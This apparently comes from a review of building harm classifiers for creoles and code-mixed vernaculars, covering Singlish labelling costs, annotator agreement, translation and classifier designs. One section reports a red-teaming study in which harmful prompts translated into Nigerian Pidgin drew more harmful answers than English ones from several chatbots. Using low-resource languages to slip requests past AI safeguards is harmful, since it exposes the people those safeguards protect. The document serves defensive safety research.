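Vocabulary is only part of the difficulty. *Wazobia Eval* (2026), a benchmark for Pidgin, covers sarcasm, indirect speech and religious expressions, and warns that models with adequate scores on ordinary sentiment tests may still miss what a speaker means. Training on more English text may not help much. According to *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs* (2022), earlier language models for Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish and Haitian Creole did best when developers trained them on the creole alone,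 without text from related languages.

### Harmful requests in Pidgin

Tweets are weak evidence of how chatbots handle requests in Pidgin. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 400 openly harmful prompts about Nigerian subjects. A native speaker translated the prompts into Pidgin, and native speakers judged a sample of the answers from six chatbots.

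| Chatbot | Refused, English | Refused, Pidgin | Harmful answer, English | Harmful answer, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 34% | 27% | 13% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 36% | 16% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 8% | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 37% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 67% | 13% | 12% |
| Aya 101 | 5% | 4% | 60% | 48% |

Each percentage is based on about 120 answers, so differences of a few points mean little. But harmful answers roughly doubled in Pidgin compared with English for Qwen3 and Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 refused almost as often in Pidgin as in English, but its remaining answers were harmful much more often. When prompts requested dangerous instructions, the average share of harmful answers was 27% in both languages, so Pidgin seems to have mattered more for other kinds of request. The chatbots did worst on prompts asking for ethnic and other stereotypes.

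Pidgin's overlap with English probably helped the chatbots understand the requests. Qwen3 understood 87% of the Pidgin prompts but only 8% of the Yoruba prompts, to which it gave almost no harmful answers. These comprehension scores are somewhat doubtful, though. The annotators judged that GPT-4o mini understood only half of the English prompts, perhaps because they counted many of its refusals as failures to understand. All six chatbots are also old by late-2026 standards.

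These results do not measure how often a guardrail would have stopped the requests. Two new guardrail benchmarks each cover ten African languages, but neither includes Nigerian Pidgin. In *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model's F1 fell from 97.3 in English to 78.3 when both the conversations and the safety rules were in African languages. In *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), nearly half of the guardrails had an F1 of 53.1 or less.

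A Pidgin test would be fairly easy to add to UbuntuGuard. It is based on English queries from the Amplify Initiative, a Google-led project in which experts from six African countries wrote prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. According to Anyanwu and colleagues, the project also collected queries in Nigerian Pidgin.

### Haitian Creole, Jamaican Patois and the rest

Searches of the web and arXiv found no dataset with harm labels for Haitian Creole, and a search of arXiv alone found none for Jamaican Patois. Such data may still exist in local archives or inside companies. No equally thorough search has been done for Mauritian Creole, Tok Pisin (spoken in Papua New Guinea) or Papiamento (spoken in Aruba, Curaçao and Bonaire), so whether they have such datasets is unknown.

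Researchers working on creoles mostly study tasks other than harm classification. *CreoleVal* (Lent, 2023) brings together tests for eight language tasks in up to 28 creoles. It provides new datasets for reading comprehension, translation and identifying relations between things named in a text, and gives access to a handful of older datasets. *Kreyòl-MT* (2024) supplies translation data for 41 creoles, and *The University of Melbourne WMT 2026 CreoleMT Submission* (2026) describes a translation system for creoles of the Pacific. *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026) tests models on Haitian culture. Such data could help a developer train a model to read a creole, but the developer would still need examples of harm.

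Papiamento and Tok Pisin have lists of toxic words. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), from a translation project at Meta, provides lists for 200 languages, with a median of 143 entries. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) includes both creoles in its study of 164 of these languages. The lists are meant to check whether a translation has introduced abuse. As *ReSeTOX* (2023) explains, a word list can't detect harm that uses none of its words.

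Such a list could miss most hateful tweets. NaijaHate's list has 134 keywords, about as many as a typical list, and 46 of the 49 hateful tweets in its random sample of Nigerian tweets contained none of them.

*Camer-Hate-FR* (Onana, 2026) contains 46,825 messages from Cameroonian social media, labeled for hate speech. Many include Camfranglais, a vernacular that mixes French, English and local languages, and Onana reports that classifiers trained on European French do poorly on them.

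## Collecting and labelling local data, and what it costs

Few creoles or code-mixed vernaculars have any text labelled for harm, so a team that wants a local classifier usually has to collect and label its own. GovTech's papers on Singlish describe this work in unusual detail, including what GovTech paid people.

### From forum comments to labels

Foo and Khoo collected about 8.9 million comments from 2020 to 2023, taken from one board of the HardwareZone forum and three Reddit forums about Singapore. Only a small minority were unsafe, partly because moderators often remove the most toxic ones.

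To find more harmful text, they listed controversial topics and offensive words, such as *ceca*, "vape" and "presidential election", and took whole threads that matched. Whole threads are more useful than single matching comments because a reply can be abusive without containing any listed word. This produced about 400,000 comments. They drew 69,000 of these at random and added 69,000 from the rest of the collection, for a total of 138,000.

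Three LLMs (GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and PaLM 2) then labelled every comment for seven categories of harm. Foo and Khoo based the categories on those of OpenAI, Perspective and Llama Guard, and on Singapore's codes of practice for internet content. Their prompt contained a short Singlish glossary, labelled examples, and instructions to give a reason for each decision and to count anything with a 50% chance of being toxic as toxic.

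Foo and Khoo chose this prompt because it did best on the 200 difficult texts that their team labelled. But they calculated its F1 only on texts where the LLMs agreed, so the score leaves out the most ambiguous ones.

The same rule applied to the training data, so the classifier that separates safe from unsafe text was trained only on the 99,597 comments (72%) on which all three LLMs gave the same verdict. This probably removed many wrong labels, but it also removed the comments that are hardest to judge, which a classifier will still have to handle in use.

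Even after the search for harmful threads, some categories had very few examples. The LLMs agreed on 7,295 toxic comments, but only 101 cases of harassment and 82 of encouraging self-harm.

### What human labels would cost

To check the LLMs, Foo and Khoo hired 95 crowd workers through TicTag, a Singaporean annotation company. Three workers labelled each of 11,997 comments, for SG$0.20 per label. TicTag estimated that each worker completed about 80 comments in half an hour, which works out at SG$32 an hour. At that rate, a worker spent about 22 seconds on each comment and its seven possible categories.

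Foo and Khoo give the rate but no totals. The following calculations use their figures:

- The check itself: 11,997 × 3 × SG$0.20 ≈ SG$7,200.
- Three human labels on all the comments: 138,000 × 3 × SG$0.20 = SG$82,800.
- Cost per harassment example: SG$82,800 ÷ 101 ≈ SG$820.

These amounts cover only the workers' pay, not TicTag's fees or staff time. The SG$820 figure applies only if a team needs nothing except harassment examples. The same money would pay for every other category, at about SG$10 for each of the 8,375 comments the LLMs labelled unsafe. Human workers might also find more than 101 cases. Even so, examples of rare harms are expensive because nearly all the money goes on reading comments that turn out to be something else.

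A team could save money by having people label only the comments that the LLMs disagreed about, where human labels add most. Three human labels on each of these 38,403 comments would cost about SG$23,000. The team could also use less data. Tan and colleagues trained LionGuard 2 on 26,207 texts, and three human labels on each would cost about SG$15,700. However, they used LLM labels to select the texts, so human checkers would see few of the harmful comments that all the LLMs had missed.

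Wages make an even bigger difference. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports paying 36 native speakers US$5 to US$24 an hour to label tweets, depending on their country, education and experience. *SCRum-9* (2025), a multilingual dataset about rumours, cost about US$8,150 at US$20 an hour. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025) paid about US$1.64 an hour for general language tasks in Hinglish. *GENDIS* (2026), which covers YouTube comments about gender, paid daily rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

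The last column of the table shows what the 414,000 labels in the Singapore calculation would cost at each rate, assuming TicTag's speed of 160 labels an hour, an eight-hour day and an exchange rate of US$0.74 to the Singapore dollar.

| Annotators | Reported pay | Pay for 414,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, harm in Singlish comments | SG$32 an hour | US$61,000 |
| Several countries, hate speech in tweets | US$5–24 an hour | US$13,000–62,000 |
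| Several languages, views on rumours | US$20 an hour | US$52,000 |
| Hinglish, general language tasks | US$1.64 an hour | US$4,200 |
| Kenya, comments about gender | US$10.47–13.92 a day | US$3,400–4,500 |
| Nigeria, comments about gender | US$8.60 a day | US$2,800 |
| India, comments about gender | US$4.40 a day | US$1,400 |

Only the first two rows concern harm labels, and the other tasks may take more or less time per text. The column therefore shows how wages affect the cost and is not a price quote for the work. At the Indian rate, replacing people with LLMs would save little money. But at that rate annotators would earn less than five dollars a day, and those labelling a harm dataset would spend much of the day reading abuse.

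Training and quality control add costs beyond the pay per label. For AfriHate, which includes Pidgin, Muhammad and colleagues trained annotators and recruited a native speaker of each language to control quality. The *SCRum-9* team held a 40-minute training session and then tested candidates on 60 examples that three experts had already labelled. A smaller language community may have few people who can supervise quality control.

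### How far the workers agreed

Foo and Khoo's three workers all agreed on whether a comment was safe or unsafe in only 52.9% of cases. The table gives the figures by category. The last column counts only comments on which the three workers all agreed with each other and the three LLMs also all agreed with each other.

| Category | Cases found by the LLMs | All three workers agreed | Workers and LLMs gave the same label |
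|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (any category) | 8,375 | 52.9% | 94.1% |
| Toxic | 7,295 | 67.3% | 97.8% |
| Hateful | 537 | 70.6% | 98.3% |
| Harassment | 101 | 82.0% | 99.6% |
| Encouraging public harm | 147 | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| Violent | 153 | 94.3% | 99.9% |
| Sexual | 695 | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Encouraging self-harm | 82 | 95.5% | 100% |

Raw agreement is hard to interpret when most texts are harmless. If three people each flagged a fifth of the comments at random, they would all agree 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52). The 52.9% could therefore reflect very little shared judgement, or much more if the workers flagged a larger share of comments. The high figure for self-harm is also weaker evidence of shared judgement than it seems, because "no" is the obvious answer for almost every comment.

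Foo and Khoo attribute the low overall figure to the workers' tendency to flag more texts as unsafe and to the subjectivity of the task. They conclude that crowdsourcing is of limited use for judging toxicity. Rushed work may also have lowered the figure, since the workers earned more per hour by spending less time on each comment.

The choice of workers also affects what counts as the majority view. Of the 95 workers, 89% were Chinese, 5% Malay and 3% Indian. Foo and Khoo say this reflects Singapore's population, but only about 74% of residents were Chinese at the 2020 census. Three Indian workers could have judged only a small share of the comments containing *ceca*, so most verdicts on that slur came from people it doesn't target.

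The 94.1% agreement between workers and LLMs is weaker support for LLM labels than it looks, because it covers only 3,332 of the 11,997 comments, or 28%. It provides no evidence about the LLMs' labels on comments where people disagreed. Foo and Khoo acknowledge this and leave the contentious cases to future research.

The figure is weak evidence even for the easy cases. When the LLMs all agreed on a comment, they labelled it unsafe about 8% of the time. If the 3,332 comments have a similar mix, a program that called every comment safe would match the LLMs about 92% of the time. For harassment, a program that always answered "no" would match them about 99.9% of the time, slightly more often than the human workers did.

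Foo and Khoo reply that LLMs with a good prompt can be more accurate and consistent than a crowd, and that a team can easily update the labels as the language changes. LLMs are consistent, but several of them can consistently make the same mistake. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that their higher agreement is a risk in a task like hate speech detection, because it can hide meaningful disagreement between people. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier research in which small changes to a prompt altered the labels. An instruction such as Foo and Khoo's 50% rule could plausibly move thousands of comments from one class to the other.

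### Comparing an LLM with individual people

A better check would include the disputed texts and compare the LLM with individual annotators, who don't always agree with the majority either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose such a procedure, the Alt-Test, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same small sample of texts.

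The test sets aside one annotator, *j*, and measures how well that person's label for a text, *i*, matches those of the remaining annotators. It does the same for the LLM's label. In a simple yes-or-no task, the score *S* is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label. The LLM wins or ties on a text if its score is at least as high as the person's:

W(i, j) = 1 if S(LLM, i, j) ≥ S(person j, i, j), otherwise 0

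ρ(j) = the average of W(i, j) over all the texts that person j labelled

ρ = the average of ρ(j) over all the annotators

Suppose six people label a comment and the test sets aside Mei, who called it safe. Of the other five, three called it unsafe and two safe. An LLM that answers "unsafe" scores 3/5 and Mei scores 2/5, so W is 1. ρ, which Calderon and colleagues call the average advantage probability, is the chance that the LLM does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator.

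A high ρ doesn't settle the matter, because ties count in the LLM's favour. If Mei and the LLM always gave the same label, ρ(j) would be 1 although neither was better. The full test therefore also calculates the reverse probability, that the person does at least as well as the LLM, and checks whether

ρ(LLM over person) > ρ(person over LLM) − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε reflects the money and effort that an LLM saves. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for comparisons with crowd workers and 0.2 for comparisons with experts. If the LLM passes against at least half of the annotators, they consider the replacement justified. An LLM can thus pass while being somewhat worse than the experts it replaces.

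Chua and colleagues used the method to choose labellers for RabakBench. Six trained annotators fluent in Singlish and six LLMs labelled the same 50 texts. Because a text can belong to several categories, *S* measured how similar two sets of labels were. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched the annotators best, and their majority vote supplied the labels for all 1,341 texts. Chua and colleagues say they chose these three by ρ, which ranks the LLMs, and not by the pass-or-fail part of the test.

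They also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that subtracts what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers agreed on 85% of texts and chance alone would give 50%, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. Gemini's kappa against the annotators' consensus was 0.72, o3-mini's was 0.69 and Claude's was 0.68. These scores are much better evidence than LionGuard 1's agreement figures because a labeller can't get a high kappa by always answering "safe".

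The sample of 50 texts is small, however. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 texts, and found that the stricter allowance of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150. RabakBench has six categories, some with two levels of severity, so the sample probably included only a few examples of the rarer harms. The three kappas differ too little to matter.

### Where LLM labellers still fail

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version of the test that doesn't require the same people to label every text. It repeatedly draws three human labels per text, replaces one with the LLM's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than 10% of the human disagreement. If people's agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.40, so the LLM may lower agreement by at most 0.04.

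They applied it to 18 LLMs and 20 datasets, most of which have nothing to do with harm. LLMs passed in 35% of the combinations with the standard prompt, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful, passed on 16 datasets with at least one prompt. But none of the LLMs passed on Measuring-Hate-Speech, the dataset closest to labelling forum abuse. Newer LLMs are evidently better labellers in general, but a team still has to test them on its own task.

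On DICES-350, a collection of chatbot conversations with safety ratings, four LLMs passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators. Only Gemma 3 12B passed when they required a pass within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. This result is relevant to the makeup of the Singapore panels because it shows that an LLM can match the majority and still misjudge what a minority finds unsafe.

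Chua and colleagues' panel could not have revealed such a problem for most of Singapore's communities. The group version of the newer test needs at least three labels per text from each group, so six annotators could cover two groups at most. Adding people to a 50-text panel costs little compared with labelling the whole dataset. At TicTag's rate, 30 people labelling 50 texts each would cost SG$300, though skilled annotators would probably charge more.

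Another problem is that Tan and colleagues labelled LionGuard 2's training data with the same three LLMs that Chua and colleagues used to label the test set, RabakBench. If all three LLMs misunderstand an expression, the classifier can learn the mistake and then be marked correct for repeating it. Human labels on the test set would remove this risk. At SG$0.20 each, three labels for each of the 1,341 texts would cost about SG$800.

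### Why translation is a poor shortcut

A team with labelled data in one language might translate it into another and keep the labels. Tan and colleagues tried this for LionGuard 2, using GPT-4o mini to translate Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil. The table gives F1 scores on the Tamil parts of three tests.

| Training data | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish only | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
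| Singlish, with Malay and Tamil translations | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
| Tamil translations only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |
| Final version: 85% Singlish, 15% English | 66.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |

The classifier did worse on Tamil when trained with the translations than when trained on Singlish alone. Tan and colleagues removed the translations. They suspect the LLM either lost the comments' toxicity in translation or misunderstood their context. Either error would leave a harmless Tamil sentence labelled "unsafe", which is worse than having no example. The published scores don't separate the effect of the Malay translations from that of the Tamil ones.

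For RabakBench, Chua and colleagues took much more care. They held workshops in which language professionals based in Singapore produced 20 reference translations each for Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In the first round, participants compared three LLM translations of each sentence and could write their own. They chose up to two favourites in the second round and one in the third.

The participants often rejected the LLMs' versions. Of the 20 final translations in each language, 11 in Chinese, 11 in Tamil and 18 in Malay came from people. In Malay, the participants often replaced standard spellings with colloquial ones to preserve the tone of the Singlish. Even after three rounds, the average overlap between their choices was only 54.5% in Malay and 67% in Chinese, so there was often no single right answer.

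GPT-4o mini then translated all 1,341 texts. The prompt for each text included the example translations whose originals were most similar to that text. Annotators rated 200 of the resulting translations and the 20 example translations on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Language | Model translations | LLM translations |
|---|---|---|
| Malay | 4.08 | 4.09 |
| Chinese | 4.07 | 3.83 |
| Tamil | 3.30 | 2.49 |

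The method worked well for Chinese and Malay but not for Tamil. Singlish borrows many words from Hokkien and Malay that have no direct Tamil equivalent, and even the model translations got a mediocre rating. Only two people rated the Tamil texts, so the exact score is uncertain.

These ratings cast some doubt on the Tamil results in RabakBench, because a translation keeps its original label even if the insult has disappeared. Bad translation can't explain all the low scores, though. Llama Guard 4 scored higher on the Tamil texts than on the Singlish originals, so much of the harm must have remained recognizable.

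*BIDWESH* (2025), a hate speech dataset in three regional dialects of Bangla, avoids inheriting labels from the source sentences. Dialect experts translated 3,061 sentences into each dialect and labelled the translations themselves. They could change a label if a sentence had become milder or harsher. But the translators already knew what each sentence was supposed to mean, so a second group of annotators would have provided a better check.

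### Keeping the data current, safe and legal

Foo and Khoo expect their classifier to become less effective as Singlish evolves, and propose labelling new comments with an updated prompt. This is cheaper than hiring a new crowd, but someone still has to notice the new words and explain them in the prompt. A keyword search based on old slang won't find these words. The random half of the LionGuard 1 data is more likely to contain unfamiliar terms, and comments that the LLMs label differently would also be a good place for a native speaker to look.

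Definitions also change. Foo and Khoo's taxonomy treats abuse over sexual orientation as hateful, but RabakBench's classes it as an insult because Chua and colleagues based their list of protected traits on Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines. An LLM can relabel a whole dataset after such a change, whereas annotators may have to be paid again to revise labels made under the old definitions.

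Repeated labelling also exposes people to more abuse. At TicTag's speed, three human labels on all 138,000 comments would take almost 2,600 hours, and half of the comments come from threads selected because they were likely to be harmful. For the smaller check, TicTag warned workers about the content and offered them mental health resources. The workers did the task in batches on their own schedules and could withdraw at any time. Chua and colleagues let annotators opt out of sensitive tasks. These are sensible precautions, but neither team reports how the work affected the annotators. Reducing the amount of abuse people must read is one of the better arguments for LLM labelling, even where wages are low.

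The right to collect comments doesn't necessarily include the right to share them. Foo and Khoo relied on Singapore's Copyright Act 2021, which allows the use of copyrighted works for computational data analysis. A team elsewhere would need to check local law and the forum's terms. Privacy is a separate issue, particularly when a team labels with commercial LLMs, which means sending people's comments to outside companies.

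Tan and colleagues released the LionGuard 2 classifier and some LLM-written examples but withheld the full training set, citing privacy and copyright. Other researchers can test the classifier, but they can't inspect most of the labels it learned from or reuse the forum comments.

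## Building a local classifier

A team with labelled data has to choose which part of the classifier to train. The cheapest option is to train a small classifier on top of an existing embedding model. The team can also fine-tune an encoder (a model that processes text but doesn't generate it), which means continuing its training on labelled examples. The most expensive option is usually to fine-tune an LLM that generates its verdict as text. The table compares five classifiers.

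| Classifier | Model that reads the text | Part the developers trained | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 1 | BGE Large, unchanged | A linear model for each category | A score for each category and one overall | Time not reported |
| LionGuard 2 | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, unchanged | A network with 0.85 million parameters | An overall score, plus scores for six harms | About 60 seconds on a CPU |
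| BanglaShield | MuRIL | All 237 million parameters | One of four levels of harm | Two A100 GPUs, time not reported |
| IndicGuard | Gemma 3 4B | Small added matrices (LoRA) | Written verdicts on the prompt and the answer, with categories | Two T4 GPUs, time not reported |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted by GovTech | Llama Guard 3 8B | Small added matrices (LoRA) | A written verdict | 16 hours on an A100 GPU |

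### A linear model on frozen embeddings

An embedding model is "frozen" if the developers leave it unchanged and train only what comes after it. LionGuard 1 gives each comment to BGE Large, an open embedding model, and applies ridge regression to the result. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, *x*:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Training chooses the weights, *w*, that make this total as small as possible:

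sum over all comments of (label − score)² + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + …)

The first part measures how far the scores are from the labels. The second part penalizes large weights, which makes the classifier less likely to rely on accidental patterns in a few examples. The developer sets the strength of the penalty, λ.

Foo and Khoo also tried two more complex classifiers, a set of decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network. Ridge regression had the highest PR-AUC for the overall verdict, at 0.819, against 0.816 for the trees and 0.792 for the network. Its lead was larger for harassment, at 0.413 against 0.386 and 0.254. But the data had only 101 harassment cases, with about 70 for training and 15 for testing, so the harassment scores are unreliable.

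The embedding model mattered far more. With ridge regression, PR-AUC was only 0.194 using SingBERT, trained on colloquial Singlish and its Malaysian counterpart, and 0.083 using HateBERT, trained on offensive Reddit comments. Random guessing would give about 0.06 to 0.08. From their training data, both models seem better suited to abuse in Singlish than the general-purpose BGE, so a team that chose by description would have picked a worse model.

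Foo and Khoo suggest that BGE Large did well because of its size and training. Neither seems to be enough alone, since a small BGE model and a large model of the older BERT type both performed poorly.

They also trained the embedding models further to predict hidden words in 500,000 unlabelled local comments. This was by far the project's heaviest computation, taking about three days on two V100 GPUs, but it had a negligible effect.

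### Two levels of severity

LionGuard 2 replaces the separate linear models with one network. Two shared layers process the embedding and pass the result to seven small output layers called "heads". Six heads each score one kind of harm, and the seventh produces the overall classification. The network is 3.2 megabytes.

Four of the six harms have two levels of severity. For hate, level 1 is a discriminatory remark, and level 2 calls for or justifies harm to a protected group. For self-harm, the levels are thoughts and actions; for sexual content, milder and explicit material; and for misconduct, socially unacceptable and illegal behaviour. Insults and violence have one level each.

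An ordinal head takes advantage of the fact that the levels have an order. It produces two probabilities:

p₁ = the probability that the text is at level 1 or above

p₂ = the probability that the text is at level 2

with 0 ≤ p₂ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1

Suppose the hate head gives a comment a p₁ of 0.80 and a p₂ of 0.30. The comment then has a 0.20 probability of being free of hate (1 − 0.80), a 0.50 probability of being discriminatory but not hate speech (0.80 − 0.30), and a 0.30 probability of being hate speech. With a threshold of 0.5 for each score, the classifier would flag the comment at level 1 only.

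If the head calculated p₁ and p₂ separately, without the constraint, it might give 0.40 for p₁ and 0.60 for p₂. The classifier would then label the comment as hate speech but not as discriminatory, and the probability of level 1 alone would be −0.20, which is impossible. A developer can prevent this by having the network estimate *q*, the probability that a harmful text is severe, and calculating p₂ as p₁ × *q*. Because *q* can't exceed 1, p₂ can't exceed p₁. In the first example, *q* would be 0.375.

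With two levels, a chatbot could offer a helpline number at any sign of self-harm and alert a person only when the level 2 score is high.

There is little evidence that LionGuard 2 recognizes severe cases reliably. On RabakBench, its F1 was 77.2 for milder sexual content and 48.8 for explicit content. It did better on illegal behaviour (59.1) than on milder misconduct (45.9). Tan and colleagues report scores for AWS on severe hate and severe self-harm, but none for LionGuard 2.

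Another problem is that the separate head for the overall verdict is sometimes inconsistent with the harm scores. On the Singlish part of RabakBench, it flagged 10% of the texts as unsafe even though no harm score reached its threshold. In another 0.6%, a harm score reached its threshold but the head didn't flag the text. Tan and colleagues kept this head because it improved F1, and they regard the mismatch as an error on the side of caution. But a moderator who receives such a flag won't know what kind of harm to look for. Using the highest harm score as the overall score would remove the mismatch but lower F1.

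The network's performance depended heavily on its training data. It reached an average F1 of 80.3 when trained on Singaporean comments alone, 45.3 with public English datasets alone, and 81.5 with both. Tan and colleagues dropped three English datasets that lowered performance. They also removed many safe texts to improve recall, which left 13% of the final training data unsafe.

### Dependence on a commercial embedding model

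Tan and colleagues trained the same network on embeddings from six models. The table gives F1 scores for five of them.

| Embedding model | Researchers' own test set | RabakBench, Singlish | RabakBench, Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 77.0 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| Cohere multilingual v3 | 72.9 | 64.2 | 56.4 |
| Cohere v4 | 69.0 | 61.1 | 3.8 |
| BGE-M3 (open) | 63.2 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
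| Snowflake Arctic 2.0 (open) | 64.3 | 44.6 | 41.7 |

OpenAI's embedding model led the next best by 24 points on the Singlish part of RabakBench but by only 4 on the researchers' own test set. Most RabakBench texts are unsafe, so a network that gives lower scores overall loses a lot of F1 there. Adjusting the threshold for each embedding model might have narrowed the gap.

The table leaves out an open model from Qwen because its published scores look wrong. Its results for Chinese, Malay and Tamil are identical to those of Cohere's older model, which suggests a copying error. Its score of 87.2 on the researchers' own test set would beat OpenAI's model, yet Tan and colleagues state that OpenAI's came first. The paper also swaps LionGuard 2's Chinese and Malay scores between two places. Thian reports 88 for Chinese and 78 for Malay in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails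 for LLMs*.

Comparing a model's embeddings of English sentences and their translations could help predict whether it will work before anyone trains a classifier on it. Tan and colleagues measured this similarity for each model. Snowflake's embeddings were the most similar for Malay and Tamil, but Snowflake had the lowest Singlish score in the table. Cohere v4's were the least similar for Tamil, and it failed almost completely in that language. Very low similarity may therefore be a warning, but high similarity doesn't guarantee a good classifier.

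LionGuard 2's network works only with embeddings from one particular OpenAI model, so any update to that model would require retraining and new tests. Every message also has to go to an outside company before LionGuard 2 can score it. Embedding takes up almost all of the processing time, since the embedding service handles about 250 tokens a second and the network about 15,000.

GovTech has since released two alternatives. LionGuard 2.1 uses Google's gemini-embedding-001, another closed commercial model, according to GovTech's demonstration page. The smaller LionGuard 2-lite uses Google's EmbeddingGemma, which anyone can download and run. GovTech's LionGuard 2 collection on Hugging Face lists 849,000 parameters for version 2.1, the same as for version 2, and 259,000 for the lite version. GovTech last updated all three on November 18, 2025. The lite version would let a team keep messages on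 its own computers, but the team should first measure how much accuracy the smaller model loses.

### Fine-tuning an encoder in three written forms

BanglaShield, the classifier that Kabir and colleagues trained on their Bangla prompts, uses no outside service. It is based on MuRIL, an encoder for Indian languages trained partly on translated and transliterated sentence pairs. Kabir and colleagues adjusted all of MuRIL's weights in ten passes through 7,172 labelled prompts, each in Bangla script, romanized and code-mixed form, or 21,516 examples in all. BanglaShield labels each prompt as safe, offensive, harmful or severe.

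The classifier labelled 0.7% of the unsafe test prompts in Bangla script as safe, 1.0% of those in mixed text and 0.4% of those in romanized text. By comparison, IndicGuard missed 30.3% of those in Bangla script.

Training on romanized, Bangla-script and mixed text was important. A version trained only on romanized prompts averaged an F1 of 0.80 across the four labels on romanized text, but 0.45 on Bangla script and 0.35 on mixed text.

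The full version reached 0.84 on romanized text and 0.88 on each of the other two forms, outperforming every version trained on a single form. The extra copies were easy to produce because a program generated them, but the program also generated the test prompts.

Kabir and colleagues also compare BanglaShield with six LLMs, the best of which had an average F1 of 0.44 in Bangla script. The comparison favours BanglaShield because the LLMs received only the names of the four labels, while BanglaShield had thousands of examples of how the researchers applied them.

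### Recognizing harm or recognizing the dataset

BanglaShield's low miss rate could be misleading, because 576 of the 698 safe test prompts are the templated product complaints. A classifier could learn that prompts in this style are safe and everything else is unsafe. Kabir and colleagues' results by source help test this. For each source, the table shows four-label accuracy in Bangla script and the accuracy of always choosing that source's most common label.

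| Source | Safe prompts | Unsafe prompts | Most common label | BanglaShield | Mean of six LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product complaints | 576 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| LinguaSafe | 88 | 594 | 42% | 78.3% | 36.4% |
| XSafety | 0 | 520 | 54% | 91.7% | 18.2% |
| BanglaSafe | 0 | 108 | 81% | 84.3% | 9.0% |
| IndicSafe | 34 | 66 | 34% | 93.0% | 51.8% |
| MultiJail | 0 | 63 | 54% | 79.4% | 24.1% |

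A program that identified each prompt's source and gave that source's most common label would be right 63% of the time without assessing harm, compared with 52% for the best LLM. BanglaShield was right 89% of the time, so it must have learned more than how to identify sources.

On BanglaSafe, a classifier that always answered "severe" would do almost as well as BanglaShield, because 88 of the 108 prompts are severe. This weakens the case Kabir and colleagues make from the result, that BanglaShield handles local harms that LLMs miss. They draw on BanglaSafe for this because its prompts come from Bangladeshi court records and news reports.

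LinguaSafe and IndicSafe provide the best test of whether BanglaShield can tell safe from unsafe prompts within a source, because they contain both. BanglaShield missed about ten unsafe prompts in Bangla script across all the sources. Even if all ten came from these two, it would have missed only 1.5% of their 660 unsafe prompts, so it evidently can tell safe from unsafe prompts there.

However, BanglaShield's false alarm rate is higher on safe prompts that are not product complaints. The published miss rate and F1 for safe prompts imply about 17 false alarms in Bangla script, or 2.4% of all safe prompts. Since BanglaShield labelled every product complaint correctly, all 17 must be among the other 122 safe prompts, a false alarm rate of about 14%. The same calculation for romanized text gives about 19%. Users with ordinary questions would probably experience rates closer to these, although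 122 prompts is a small sample.

### Fine-tuning an LLM

Adjusting all the weights of an LLM with billions of parameters takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

*B* and *A* are thin matrices, *r* is their shared inner dimension, and α scales the addition. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. With *r* set to 8, *B* and *A* together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

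Tan and colleagues used LoRA to adapt the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and compared it with an early version of LionGuard 2 on about 31,000 Singlish sentences. On the Singlish part of RabakBench, LionGuard 2 scored an F1 of 85.8 after 60 seconds of training on a CPU, while Llama Guard 3 scored 89.8 after 16 hours on an A100 GPU. On the researchers' own test set, LionGuard 2 scored 82.9 and Llama Guard 3 scored 82.1. A version of Snowflake's embedding model, fine-tuned for three hours on a cheaper GPU, did worse on both tests, scoring 67.3 on RabakBench and 74.1 on the researchers' set.

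The 4-point lead on RabakBench is hard to interpret because a program that flagged every text would score about 87, between the two classifiers' scores. The lead could reflect fewer misses, fewer false alarms or both. Llama Guard 3 might also have improved with more tuning, since Tan and colleagues report only one configuration.

The difference in training time is clearer, though the 60 seconds almost certainly exclude computing the embeddings. At 250 tokens a second, the embedding service would process only 15,000 tokens in that time, which is less than one token for every two sentences. But a team can store and reuse the embeddings, so it could try ten mixtures of training data in about ten minutes, whereas ten runs of Llama Guard 3 would take almost a week on one GPU. Fast retraining also helps when new slang appears.

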